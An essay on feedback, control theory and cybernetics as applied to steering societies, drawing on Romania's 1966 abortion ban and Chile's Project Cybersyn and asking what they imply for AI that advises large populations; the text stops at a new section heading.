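# How societies respond to steering, and what this implies for AI that advises large populations

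## Feedback, control and what it means to steer a population

Steering a population means trying to change the behaviour or views of a large number of people. Governments do it with taxes, laws and campaigns, and companies do it with prices and advertising. AI systems now do a growing share of it by ordering the posts people see, picking the roads they drive and answering their questions about work, health and politics. People react by changing their plans, finding ways round a rule or copying their neighbours, and these reactions alter what the steering achieves and sometimes undo it.

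Much of the theory for such cases comes from engineering. During the Second World War the American mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns at moving planes, a problem in which each observation has to correct the next shot. He later named the field cybernetics and defined it as the science of "communication and control in the animal and the machine". In *Control*, an essay on digital technology and social order, the political economist Mueller points out that this definition leaves out society. Whether society belongs there is still disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing what the engineers claimed.

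### Balancing and reinforcing loops

In a feedback loop, the result of an action changes the next action. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and switches the heater on or off. The heater changes the room's temperature, which changes the next measurement. This is balancing feedback, because it pushes the temperature back after it moves. (Engineers call it negative feedback, but "negative" here doesn't mean bad.) Sweating does the same for body heat. Bolouri, in *Distributed, Multi-Layered Regulation as Governance*, gives the example of someone who sees a nail leaning after the first hammer blow and angles the next blow to straighten it.

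Reinforcing feedback, also called positive feedback, pushes a quantity further in the direction it is already moving. Ice reflects sunlight, so when some of it melts, the darker surface underneath absorbs more heat and more ice melts. A queue outside a restaurant can grow in the same way if passers-by take it for a recommendation and join it. Such loops stop when the ice or the customers run out, but their effects can last. Bolouri describes a tide sensor with a reinforcing loop inside. It switches to "high" only when the water rises above an upper threshold, and back to "low" only when the water drops below a lower one. Between the two thresholds, the reading depends on where the water was before. This is useful in a tide sensor because passing waves no longer trip it. In a society, the same property means that a change can persist after its cause has gone, which social scientists call path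 dependence.

### Gain, delay and a correction that makes things worse

How a balancing loop behaves depends largely on its gain, meaning how strongly it responds to a deviation of a given size, and on its delay, the time between a change and the response to it. Suppose the water is cold in a shower with a long pipe. The bather turns the tap toward hot, feels no change, and turns it further. When the hot water arrives, he turns the tap back too far. Each adjustment makes sense given the temperature he feels, but that temperature reflects where the tap was set several seconds earlier.

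A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that some quantity ought to sit at zero and that a shock pushes it to 100. Each period a controller subtracts *g* times the deviation, but the figure on the controller's desk is always one period old. If *x* stands for the deviation and *n* for the period, then

$$x_{n+1} = x_n - g\,x_{n-1}.$$

Nothing happens in the first period, because the controller still has the reading of zero from before the shock. After that everything depends on *g*:

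| Period | g = 0.2 | g = 0.8 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | −20 |
| 3 | 60 | −60 | −140 |
| 4 | 44 | −76 | −116 |
| 5 | 32 | −28 | 52 |
| 6 | 23 | 33 | 191 |
| 7 | 17 | 55 | 129 |
| 8 | 12 | 29 | −101 |
| 9 | 9 | −15 | −255 |
| 10 | 6 | −38 | −134 |

When *g* is 0.2, the deviation shrinks smoothly. At 0.8, the controller keeps correcting after the need has passed, so the quantity overshoots to −76, swings back to 55 and only gradually settles. At 1.2, each swing is wider than the last. If the controller has up-to-date figures and *g* is still 1.2, the deviation goes from 100 to −20, 4 and then −0.8, so it is almost gone after three steps. The widening swings are therefore caused by the one-period delay in the controller's information, since the same correction works well without it.

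The exact limit is known. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-X_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, quotes it from earlier work by Levin and May and by Kuruklis: with information *k* periods old, the deviation dies away if and only if

$$0 < g < 2\cos\frac{k\pi}{2k+1}.$$

With no delay, the ceiling on *g* is 2. One period of delay lowers it to 1, two periods to 0.62, five to 0.28 and ten to 0.15. The older the figures, the gentler the correction has to be, even when an official who has just learnt that things went wrong a year ago wants to make up for lost time.

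If a steering effort works through people who follow advice, its gain grows with the number who follow it. Suppose the advice produces a *g* of 0.12 when one person in ten follows it and 1.2 when everyone does. The first case settles without a swing, and the second is the right-hand column of the table, even though the wording of the advice and the delay are the same in both. Effects in real populations don't add up so neatly, and the model is too crude to use for forecasts. But it still gives a good reason to ask about coverage, the share of a population that receives the same advice or treatment, before asking whether the advice is good.

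A regulator can avoid the delay by responding to the causes of trouble before the deviation appears. Conant and Ashby (1970) illustrate this with a cow in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A centre in the cow's brain produces more heat if the blood cools, but the blood has to cool first. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, however, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already registered the cold. Conant and Ashby argue that correcting a deviation after it appears always leaves some variation, while a regulator that responds to the causes can in principle leave none. But someone must first work out which causes matter, or evolution must have shaped the regulator to respond to them.

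### Enough responses for the disturbances

A regulator with good timing still fails if it lacks a suitable response. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, turned this into a theorem. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) presents it as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturber picks a row, the regulator sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Suppose there are twelve disturbances and three responses, and that under any one response, different disturbances give different outcomes. Each outcome can then appear only once in each column, so it can result from at most three of the disturbances. Twelve disturbances therefore leave at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes, however skilfully the regulator plays. To hold the outcome to a single value, the regulator needs at least twelve responses.

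This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby summed up as "variety can destroy variety". He preferred to measure variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. The variety of the outcomes is then at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. With the numbers above, that minimum is 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, or four outcomes.

Ashby noted that the law doesn't depend on experiment. It follows from how entries can be arranged in a rectangular table, so no new device will overturn it. But it assumes that no outcome repeats within a column, and often outcomes do repeat, because one response can handle several disturbances, as a good coat deals with rain, sleet and snow. If each outcome can occur up to *k* times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes drops to 12/(3*k*), and with *k* = 4 three responses may be enough for one steady outcome.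 *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, calls this passive absorption of shocks buffering. Ashby contrasted the tortoise, which is protected by its shell, with the fencer, who has to see each thrust coming and parry it. Societies get a good deal of passive protection from savings, spare stocks and habits. A regulator also doesn't usually need one exact outcome, and Ashby counted regulation as successful if outcomes stayed within an acceptable range.

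The law implies that one instruction for everybody cannot produce the same result for people whose situations differ in ways that matter to the result. It does not prove that central control of a large population must fail, because it concerns the number of responses available, wherever they sit. A central authority can gain responses by delegating or by writing rules that vary with circumstances, and a decentralized system that lacks the right responses faces the same limit. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to social systems and adds time and reach to it. It argues that an organization can have plenty of power on paper and still lack variety, because it cannot intervene often enough or because its decision-making never uses the options it has. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve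 them. In those terms, steering is an attempt, and an actor has control only to the extent that the attempt reliably works.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

A regulator that has the right response available must still choose it. Conant and Ashby's much-quoted claim about what this requires is also their paper's title: "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." Taken at face value, it means nobody can steer an economy or an electorate without a model of it.

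Conant and Ashby's theorem is more modest. In their setup, a system falls into one of several states at random, the regulator observes the state and responds, and the state and response together determine the outcome. They call a regulator optimal if the outcomes vary as little as possible. Their measure of variation is Shannon entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes spread. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response for each state, so its response is a function of the state.

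The proof is short. Suppose that in some state a regulator tosses a coin between two responses that lead to different outcomes. One of these outcomes is at least as common overall as the other. If the regulator always picks the response that leads to that outcome, the distribution of outcomes becomes more uneven and its entropy falls, so the coin-tossing regulator was not optimal. Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* works through a case with three equally likely states. With a coin toss in one of them, the usual outcome occurs five times in six and the entropy is 0.65 bits; without the coin toss, the entropy is zero. If both responses lead to the same outcome, the coin toss does no harm, but the theorem still excludes it because it covers only the simplest optimal regulators.

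Conant and Ashby acknowledged part of the gap between their theorem and its title, conceding that some optimal regulators are not models in their sense, though these are "unnecessarily complex". A larger part comes from their loose definition of "model". It requires one fixed response for each state, but the response can be the same for every state, and Harwood remarks that it is hardly sensible to call a regulator that always does the same thing a model of anything. Low entropy is also a strange standard of success, since a thermostat that reliably holds a living room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit meets it perfectly. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, concludes that such a permissive definition gives no evidence that a successful agent needs an internal model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) objects instead that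 the premises are highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

A newer theorem comes closer to the slogan. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that keeps itself and its surroundings within acceptable bounds. They prove that an observer can always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about those surroundings that change consistently as new input arrives. This holds for every regulator as they define it, with no condition about simplicity. However, the model may be trivial, and it belongs to the observer's interpretation as much as to the agent.

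The 1970 proof holds only if the frequencies of the system's states stay constant, or change slowly enough for the regulator's mapping to change with them. When the system is a population, people who study the regulator and adjust their conduct to it change those frequencies, and they have no reason to do so slowly. The theorem therefore cannot support a planner's claim that a good enough model will do, or a critic's claim that planning needs a model nobody could build.

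### What makes a society different from a thermostat

Complexity science, a loose field that spans physics, biology and economics, starts from this kind of mutual adjustment. A complex adaptive system has many interacting parts that adapt to their surroundings and to each other; cities, financial markets and ecosystems are the usual examples. Such systems show emergence, which means that their large-scale behaviour is hard to deduce from their parts. A flock of starlings, for example, turns away from a hawk although no bird directs the turn. The parts of a complex adaptive system also adapt to attempts at control. When a city widens a highway, the extra space attracts new drivers and the jam returns. The response is also nonlinear, meaning out of proportion to the intervention, because balancing loops absorb some changes entirely while reinforcing loops amplify others. Often several parts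 can do the same job, so closing one street moves the cars to the next one.

The COVID-19 pandemic provides an example of a feedback loop. For stretches of the pandemic, people grew careless as case counts fell and careful again as they rose. As a result, the number of people each patient infected stayed near one, and policies meant to lower it achieved surprisingly little. The effect resembled that of a thermostat, although no one had chosen the target and it emerged from millions of separate decisions.

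If "complex" just means hard to predict, the claim that complex systems are hard to control adds little. Many of the favourite examples, including the widened highway, describe a single attempt, whereas a government that tries something, watches the result and tries again learns from each failure. "Interactions and feedback" can also explain any disappointment after the fact, which is a weakness in an explanation. The account is useful when it specifies who adapts, to what, how fast and how strongly.

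Steering a society differs from controlling a shower or a thermostat because the parts that adapt are people. People have aims of their own, and a taxpayer may benefit from using a loophole. When people pursuing their own aims react in ways that cancel an intervention's intended effect, researchers call this policy resistance. People also anticipate the controller and respond before a change takes effect. When drivers hear that petrol will cost more from Monday, they queue on Sunday. A published forecast can similarly change people's behaviour and so alter the outcome it forecasts, which computer scientists call performative prediction. People also disagree about the target. If two members of a household want different temperatures, a better thermostat will not resolve their disagreement.

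Mueller rests his case against a cybernetics of society on this last difference. He argues that a firm resembles a machine in that it is supposed to have one well-specified objective, while a society contains many people and organizations with conflicting goals. A society has no steersman, and in his view most attempts to supply one have failed in practice or threatened freedom. Laszlo (1984), in *Cybernetics in an Evolving Social System*, is more hopeful. He argues that societies contain both balancing and reinforcing feedback, and remain governable even in unstable periods, when control passes to shifting movements at the edges that the system selectively amplifies. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Laszlo's unstable periods have no single steersman either. Neither writer shows that steering has no effect, and traffic laws plainly work. But Bolouri describes norms, gossip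 and reputation as regulation that people impose on one another, which suggests why a new intervention, added to the many feedback loops already running, so rarely acts alone.

### Where AI enters, and the difference between one person and everyone

AI systems act on populations in at least four ways. Ranking decides the order in which people see posts, search results or products. Routing sends people along particular paths, as a navigation app does with drivers. Nudging changes how a choice is presented, through a default setting or a well-timed reminder, without changing the options. Advising answers a person's question in words, as a chatbot does. A single product may do all four, but their feedback loops differ. The operator of a feed can count clicks within seconds, although a click is a poor guide to what someone would want on reflection. Traffic data reach a navigation company within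 minutes. The developer of a chatbot may never find out whether a user took the advice or how things turned out, which corresponds to a very long delay in the numerical example.

AI now advises people on a new scale. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study written partly inside OpenAI, reports that about 700 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, were using ChatGPT weekly in July 2025 and sending about 18 billion messages a week. That count is more than a year old and covers only one product, so the total number of chatbot users is probably well above it by now.

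With coverage on that scale, it is important to distinguish the individual effect from the population effect. The individual effect is the change in a treated person compared with an untreated one while everything else stays the same. The population effect is the change in the whole population, including untreated people, once everyone has reacted. Suppose that 200 equally able children compete for 100 places at a school, so that each has a 50% chance. A tutor takes on ten of them and raises their chance to 70%. These ten now fill seven places on average, which leaves 93 for the other 190 children, whose chance falls to about 49%. A trial comparing the two groups would show a benefit of about 21 points, and the ten would indeed be better off. If the tutor instead takes all 200, there are still only 100 places, so each child's chance returns to 50%. The tutoring may still teach the children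 something useful, but its population effect on admission is zero, even though its individual effect is about 20 points.

The effect on a population can also be larger than a small trial would suggest. A vaccine that stops transmission protects people who never had it, so vaccinating a whole town does more good than you would expect from comparing a few vaccinated and unvaccinated residents. Whether the population effect is larger or smaller depends on whether the feedback loops between people are reinforcing or balancing, and a trial with a few hundred participants will usually be too small to trigger those loops. Multiplying the trial's result by the number of users gives the population effect only if nobody else reacts.

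## State steering in Romania and Chile

In October 1966 the government of Romania's communist leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, issued Decree 770 to raise the birth rate. The decree applied to most women of childbearing age from the start, without a pilot. Five years later Chile's socialist government began work on Project Cybersyn, a computer network for managing nationalized factories. Romania's government ordered an outcome and punished people who obstructed it. Cybersyn's designers wanted the people closest to a problem to correct it, with the government stepping in only if they failed.

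### What Decree 770 changed

Romania legalized abortion in 1957, but women had almost no access to modern contraceptives. By the mid-1960s doctors were performing 1.1 million abortions a year. *The remarkable story of Romanian women's struggle to manage their fertility*, by Horga, Gerdts and Potts, puts this at 3.9 per woman over a lifetime, the highest number on record. The American systems analyst Donella Meadows writes in a column that an abortion cost about $2 at a local clinic and that there were four for every live birth. When a government decree closed the clinics to most women, it took away their usual method of birth control. Meadows writes that Ceaușescu wanted a larger labour force.

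The decree banned abortion, with exceptions for women who already had four children, had become pregnant through rape or incest, or faced a danger to their lives. Older women were also exempt, and Our World in Data's *The human cost of unsafe abortions* (2026) gives the age limit as 45, then 40, then 45 again. The government suspended imports of contraceptives and cut local production to a minimum, according to Pop-Eleches's *The Supply of Birth Control Methods, Education and Fertility* (2009). But the decree never made using them a crime, as the demographer Lyman Stone points out in *Coercive Pronatalism Worked And Was Evil* (2026). The government also paid mothers a grant of about $85, close to a month's wage, and raised the monthly child allowance by $3.

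Demographers usually track births with the total fertility rate. This is the number of children a woman would have if, at each age, she gave birth at the rate recorded for women of that age in a single year. In Romania it rose from 1.93 in 1966 to 3.69 in 1967, as Sobotka, Matysiak and Brzozowska (2019), in *Policy responses to low fertility*, show. Horga and colleagues give the figures for later years:

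| Years | Children per woman |
|---|---|
| 1966 | 1.93 |
| 1967 | 3.69 |
| 1970 | 2.9 |
| 1980–84 | 2.2 |
| 1985–89 | about 2.3 |
| 1990, after repeal | 1.8 |
| 1993–94 | 1.4 |

Births jumped so quickly because the decree surprised people. Women who were pregnant, or soon would be, lost access to abortion before they could find a substitute. Finding one took years, so births stayed high for a while. *Abortion Ban and the Next Generation's Family Formation Decisions* (Köksal, Balbo and Billari, 2026) cites figures from earlier work showing that Romania's fertility rate averaged about 3.21 from 1967 to 1971, against 2.15 in five other Soviet bloc countries.

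### How people got round the ban, and what it cost them

Some women bought contraceptives illegally. Many more had illegal abortions, often performed by people with no medical training, who used unsterile instruments or poisons. When a procedure went wrong, women had reason to avoid hospital, because police investigated suspected abortions and courts imprisoned both women and abortionists.

The government answered by watching women more closely. It required working women to attend monthly gynaecological examinations, and Our World in Data reports that those who did not attend lost their rights to medical care and pensions. Married couples who remained childless for two years without a medical reason paid extra tax. In the mid-1980s the government also began requiring a woman to have five children, rather than four, to qualify for a legal abortion. Pop-Eleches attributes the small rise in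 births after 1984 to these tighter rules.

Maternal deaths in Romania rose from 85 per 100,000 live births in 1965 to 169 in 1989. Abortion accounted for 147 of those 169, while deaths from other complications of pregnancy and birth kept falling, as they did elsewhere in Europe. The new government repealed the abortion restrictions within days of Ceaușescu's fall in December 1989, and a year later the maternal death rate had fallen to 84. It is hard to think of a cause other than the restrictions that would explain both the rise in abortion deaths and its sudden end.

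Our World in Data puts the total number of abortion deaths at about 10,000. Hannah Ritchie, who wrote the article, found that figure in several places but couldn't trace it to a solid original source, so she made her own estimate. She assumed an average of 100 abortion deaths per 100,000 live births, multiplied that rate by the number of births between 1966 and 1989, and got about 9,500. The order of magnitude is therefore plausible, although the exact number is unknown. Families also gave up many of the children they hadn't planned. Köksal and colleagues cite unofficial estimates that parents abandoned or institutionalized between 150,000 and 200,000 children during the ban, many of them in dirty and badly understaffed orphanages.

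### Whether the decree worked

Ceaușescu wanted a larger population, but a rise in the yearly birth rate does not always lead to a lasting increase. Suppose every woman has two children, one at 24 and one at 28, so the total fertility rate is 2. One year, all the women aged 26 have their second child two years early. Women of 24, 26 and 28 all give birth that year, so the rate rises to 3. Two years later, the early mothers are 28 and have no more children, so the rate falls to 1. Every woman still has two children, and after the dip the population is no larger than it would have been.

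To exclude such changes in timing, demographers count how many children women have had by the end of their childbearing years. They disagree about the results for Romania. Sobotka and colleagues report that family size had been falling fast in earlier generations, but rose from 2.29 children among women born in 1930 to 2.46 among those born in 1946. Pop-Eleches, who also used census data on Hungarian women for comparison, estimates a larger gain of about 0.5 children for women who spent most of their fertile years under the ban. He calls this an upper bound on the effect that a change in access to birth control can have.

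Geruso and Spears (2026) are more sceptical in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*. They compare Romania with neighbouring Bulgaria and find that completed family size in Romania did not keep rising relative to Bulgaria's while the decree was in force. Stone objects to relying on a single country for comparison. He uses the average of several neighbours, accounts for how long each generation lived under the rules, and finds that the most exposed women had larger families than women in any of the comparison countries. Stone's argument is stronger, because family size in Bulgaria might have changed for unrelated reasons.

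Fertility fell by 30% almost immediately after the repeal, which also suggests that the ban was still keeping births up in 1989, despite people's efforts to get around it. The collapse of communism could have caused such a fall by itself, so Pop-Eleches compared Romanian women with women in Moldova, where most people are ethnically Romanian and abortion had remained legal throughout. Although Moldova's economy shrank even more than Romania's, the comparison still indicates that the repeal had a large effect.

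The decree therefore raised the number of children Romanian women had, by between 0.17 and 0.5 each on the estimates above. The total fertility rate had jumped by 1.76 in the first year, so a forecast based on that year would have overestimated the increase several times over. Dumanescu and Bolovan (2022) understate the decree's effect when they conclude that the measures caused "only damages, pain and deaths". They are right, however, that fertility came close to its old level by the end, and that women harmed their health and sometimes died in bringing it back down.

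Educated women could get round the ban more easily because they knew more about contraception and had better access to illegal help, so the law changed the lives of poorer women more. After the repeal, the total fertility rate fell from 3.22 to 2.10 among women with only a primary education, and from 1.41 to 1.02 among university graduates.

It is also unclear how much of the rise came from coercion. Stone notes that fifth births rose by 53% between 1966 and 1970, even though women with four children could still have legal abortions. He attributes this increase to the government's payments and tax breaks. But contraceptives were scarce for these women too, so money isn't the only possible explanation.

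### Policy resistance

Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had a general explanation for disappointments of this kind. He founded system dynamics, a method of simulating feedback loops on a computer. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, which grew out of his October 1970 testimony to a committee of the US Congress, Forrester (1971) argues that government programmes often achieve nothing or make matters worse because their designers misunderstand the feedback around them. In *The Next Great Frontier*, he argues that people usually understand the decisions made around them, including who knows what and how they act on it, but go wrong when they try to work out in their heads what all those decisions will produce together.

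Meadows, who had worked with Forrester's methods, describes policy resistance in her textbook *Thinking in Systems* (2009) as a recurring pattern that arises when two or more actors pull the same quantity towards different goals. The Romanian government tightened its rules when the birth rate fell below the level it wanted, while couples looked for ways to avoid a birth that would make their family larger than they wanted. Each side was running a balancing loop, correcting departures from its own goal, and the struggle could continue even if both were rational and well informed.

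*System Dynamics*, a blog series that applies Meadows's account to Romania, claims that any push on such a system provokes "an exactly compensating pull". That doesn't follow from the structure, as a little algebra shows. Let *x* be the number of children per woman. The state pushes it towards a goal *S* with strength *a*, and families push it towards their own goal *F* with strength *b*. It comes to rest where the two pushes are equal:

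$$a(S-x)=b(x-F), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{aS+bF}{a+b}.$$

Suppose the state wants four children per woman, families want two, and families push four times as hard as the state against a gap of the same size. The result is 2.4 children. If the state then doubles its strength, the result rises to 2.67, so both sides are pushing two-thirds harder for a gain of about a quarter of a child. The result stays at 2.4 only if families double their strength too. These numbers are invented, but Romania's history resembles the case of partial cancellation. Births settled somewhat above the old level, rose slightly with extra enforcement in the 1980s, and dropped when the pressure ended.

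Meadows lists three ways out of such a contest. An actor can overpower the others, stop pushing, or look for a goal that everyone shares. Romania tried to overpower its people for 23 years, then abruptly stopped pushing. Some other communist countries came closer to a shared goal by making it easier for people to have the children they already wanted. In 1976 East Germany, where abortion was legal and contraceptives were free, gave mothers of two or more children a year of paid leave and shorter working hours. Czechoslovakia offered young couples cheap loans and wrote off part of the debt when they had children. Sobotka and colleagues estimate that such measures added 0.10 to 0.25 births per woman in East Germany and the Czech lands.

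Those gains are modest and overlap with the lower estimates for Romania. Shared goals don't guarantee success, since an earlier East German package, introduced in 1972, coincided with a further fall in births. But couples who found a loan or a year's leave unhelpful could ignore it without resorting to an illegal abortion.

### Forrester's city and its assumptions

Forrester's best-known example was a city. In *Urban Dynamics* (1969), he simulated 250 years of growth and decline on a fixed area of land, then tested the usual remedies for poverty. In the simulation, job programmes, training and federal subsidies did little good, and building cheap housing did harm. The new homes attracted poor families from elsewhere and took up land that businesses could have used, so more people competed for fewer jobs. He recommended demolishing slum housing to make room for industry.

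Critics, among them the Harvard economist John Kain, replied that Forrester had put these conclusions into the model himself. A smaller model makes the objection easier to see. In it, poor families move to a city as long as its homes per family plus its jobs per family total more than 1.8, the level available elsewhere. A city with 100,000 families, 90,000 homes and 90,000 jobs is at that level. It then builds 10,000 homes, which raises the total to 1.9. Newcomers arrive until there are about 105,600 families and the total is back at 1.8. Homes per family have risen from 0.90 to 0.95, but jobs per family have fallen from 0.90 to 0.85.

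In this model, no housing programme can leave poor families better off by their own measure. This result follows entirely from the assumption that people keep arriving until every advantage has gone. If moving is expensive, or if families care about friends and relatives as well as homes and jobs, part of the benefit will remain. The result depends just as much on the assumption that conditions elsewhere stay fixed. When every city builds homes at the same time, conditions elsewhere improve too, and families have less reason to move. A programme that fails in one city might therefore succeed if every city in the country adopts it.

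Forrester's model was much richer than this one, but it too placed a single city, without suburbs, in an unlimited outside world that the city did not affect. The objection also applies to his later model of the whole world. When the magazine *Reason* reprinted the 1971 article, the editor's introduction to *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems (Part II)* warned that the article's remarks on population and pollution described the model, "not necessarily… the real world". Feedback in cities may still be real. A simulation can show what would follow if people reacted in certain ways, but measurements like those from Romania are needed to establish whether they do and how strongly.

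### How Cybersyn was meant to work

Chile's experiment began in July 1971, when Fernando Flores, a young engineer in the government of the newly elected socialist president, Salvador Allende, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to management. The government was taking over many firms and lacked experienced people to run them, so Flores invited Beer to try out his ideas on a national scale. Beer and a small Chilean team drafted the plan in ten frantic days before he met Allende, whose support the project needed. The historian Eden Medina describes these events in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

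Medina's *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006) describes the project's two main components, which were models of individual factories and a network that carried economic data between the factory floor and the government. To model a factory, engineers visited it, charted how materials moved through it, and picked out the few figures that would reveal trouble early, such as raw material stocks, output, and the share of workers absent. The factory then sent these figures to the capital, Santiago, by telex, a network of connected typewriters. Chile had few computers, and a single mainframe did most of the project's processing.

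Raw figures from a cement works and a textile mill are hard to compare, so Beer turned them into ratios. He distinguished what a plant was producing, what it could produce immediately with its existing equipment, and what it could produce if its bottlenecks were removed. For example, a mill might make 60 tonnes of cloth a week when it could make 80 with its existing equipment and 100 with a better dyeing shop. Beer called the first ratio, 60/80 or 0.75, productivity, and the second, 80/100 or 0.8, latency. Multiplying them gives the mill's overall performance, 0.6. From the separate ratios, a manager can see whether to look at the way people work or at the dyeing shop, which he can't see from the 0.6 alone.

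Next, a program called Cyberstride looked for signs of change. Every factory has good and bad days, and an official who reacts to each of them will mostly be responding to random variation. The program used a recently developed statistical method to weigh whether each new figure was ordinary variation, a single freak reading, a lasting jump to a new level, or the start of a trend. If the figures pointed to a real change, the program issued an alert.

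The alert went to the factory first. Its managers had a set time to deal with the problem, and nobody above them heard about it if they succeeded. If the time ran out, the alert moved up to the committee for that branch of industry, then to the committee for the wider sector, and eventually to the state development corporation that oversaw the nationalized firms. The design also included a simulator of the national economy, written in a programming language developed by Forrester's group, and an operations room where officials would discuss the results.

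Beer left the first response to the factory because people there know more about the machines and can act sooner. A ministry also cannot have a suitable response ready for every disturbance in hundreds of plants, which is the problem of requisite variety again. He generalized this in his viable system model, a scheme for any organization that has to survive in a changing environment. Operating units run themselves. Above them, some people coordinate the units so that they don't disrupt one another's work, others allocate resources and check results, others watch the outside world, and a final group sets policy. Each operating unit has the same structure within it. The P2P Foundation's *Stafford Beer's Organizational Cybernetics* describes the aim as coping with change while preserving both the autonomy of the parts and the coherence of the whole.

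### What happened in Chile

The government never completed Cybersyn. Telex links and early versions of the software operated, and designers built a prototype operations room, but Medina, quoted by Mueller, concluded that real-time data for most of the economy "remained a pipe dream". Information often travelled too slowly to be useful. Berrisford, who writes about systems theory, quotes an account of a cement-factory manager who saw that he might run out of coal, went to the mine himself and solved the problem. Several days later, Cybersyn sent him a warning about a possible coal shortage. After a few such experiences, a manager has little reason to keep filling in the reports, which leaves the system with even less data.

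The telex network did prove useful in October 1972, when truck owners opposed to Allende stopped work and shopkeepers and professional associations joined them. Officials used the telex machines to find out which roads were open and where goods were running short, and to direct the trucks whose drivers were still willing to work. One official later recalled that about 200 trucks had kept essential supplies moving into Santiago while some 40,000 drivers were on strike.

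That recollection comes from someone with a personal interest in the story, and nobody knows how the government would have managed with ordinary telephones. Officials had mainly used the telex lines to talk to each other, so the strike did not test Cyberstride's statistical alerts or the rule that gave factories time to respond. The network also did not stop the strike, which ended only after Allende brought senior military officers into his cabinet in November.

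On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew the government, and Allende died that day. The coup also ended Cybersyn, but that is no evidence that the design was unworkable. The system had never run as designed for long enough to show whether factories corrected problems sooner with the alerts, and there was no comparison group of similar factories outside the network. Chile's high inflation, shortages and political conflict could each have hidden an effect of better management. The strike is therefore only weak evidence that the design worked.

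In a report on the project, Beer accepted that it had met its technical objectives but complained that colleagues had dismissed his proposals for reorganizing the state as politically unrealistic. Without those changes, he wrote, the result was "an old system of government with some new tools". His complaint had merit, because a ministry can use the same alerts to support a factory's managers or to interfere with them, and the software doesn't determine which.

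Some critics saw the scheme as a threat to freedom for that reason. Thomas examines the charge and concludes that the leaders of Allende's government were not hostile to political freedom or democracy. That may well be true, but a later government can use a network in ways that the people who commissioned it did not intend, and a dictatorship controlled Chile little more than two years after Flores's letter.

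### Whether a centre can know enough, or steer at all

In 1945, long before Cybersyn, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no central planner could collect the knowledge an economy uses. He pointed out that much of it concerns particular circumstances, such as an idle machine or a half-empty ship. The people who have this knowledge often cannot put it into a report, and even if they can, it may be out of date by the time it arrives. Statistics leave it out altogether because they combine things that differ in ways that matter. Hayek concluded that decisions should be made by the people who know these circumstances firsthand.

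But that person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices could provide that knowledge. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and buyers around the world use less of it without having to know why it has become scarce.

Mueller thinks Hayek could have told Cybersyn's designers thirty years earlier that they would fail. That seems fair for the part of the project that aimed at a real-time picture of the economy. But Beer's design accepts much of what Hayek said. It leaves routine decisions to the factory, sends upward only the problems the factory has failed to solve, and doesn't require the centre to know how a cement plant runs. *The science of the unknowable*, a study of Beer's career, finds the same attitude in all his projects: however much people learn about the world, it will keep surprising them, so knowledge cannot give them full control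 over it.

Beer's method is more convincing for detecting trouble inside a plant than for deciding who should get scarce goods, a question Beer does not fully answer. If the cement works gets more coal, a steelworks or a power station may get less. An alert shows that the cement works is short of coal, but not who else needs it or how much they would give up to have it. Prices can supply that information, but they did so badly in Chile at the time because Allende's government had fixed many of them. Without usable prices, somebody higher up has to compare the claims and faces the difficulty Hayek described.

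Governments may also fail to act on better information. The political scientist Margaret Levi makes this objection to cybernetic accounts of government in the Niskanen Center's *When politics dams feedback*. Her example is the Colorado River, where states, farmers and federal agencies divided the water among themselves. She argues that the authorities ignored small farmers, indigenous peoples and Mexico because of power and politics, and that better communication would not have changed this. Romania is a harsher example, because the government tightened its abortion rules again in 1985 while growing numbers of women were dying from illegal abortions.

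Beer's Project Cyberfolk would have given citizens a dial to register how happy or unhappy they felt during a political broadcast, and the combined reading would have gone straight to the government. Mueller objects that the plan never specified how a reading would turn into law or whether it would bind anyone. The British blogger Harrowell worries that the feedback loop could work too well, with a leader and the public settling into exchanging "jolts of outrage". They would then respond promptly to each other without learning whether the policy works.

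The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann doubted that politics could steer the rest of society. He saw modern society as a set of separate systems, each of which deals with the world in its own terms. The economy deals in payments, the law in what is legal, and science in what is true. A government can pass a law or spend money, but the economy adjusts only to the change in costs, and in its own way. In his view, politics can disturb other systems but cannot control how they respond.

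Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist, debated with Luhmann in the late 1980s whether politics can steer. He replied that only people and organizations act, and that many of them work in several of Luhmann's systems at once. A trade union understands wages, labour law and elections, and it can make a bargain with a government and keep it. Scharpf had compared how four European countries dealt with the economic crises of the 1970s, and found that similar policies worked better in some than in others, depending on their institutions. He concluded that the question has to be answered through research, case by case.

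Luhmann's position is difficult to test, because he could describe even a doubling of the birth rate as families reacting to a disturbance in their own way. Scharpf's reply leads to a more definite prediction. If steering depends on bargains that organizations can make and keep, it should be easier when a government deals with a few large unions and employers' associations than with millions of households. Nobody in Romania could have bargained with Ceaușescu on behalf of all couples and promised that they would have more children.

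## Public opinion that moves against government policy

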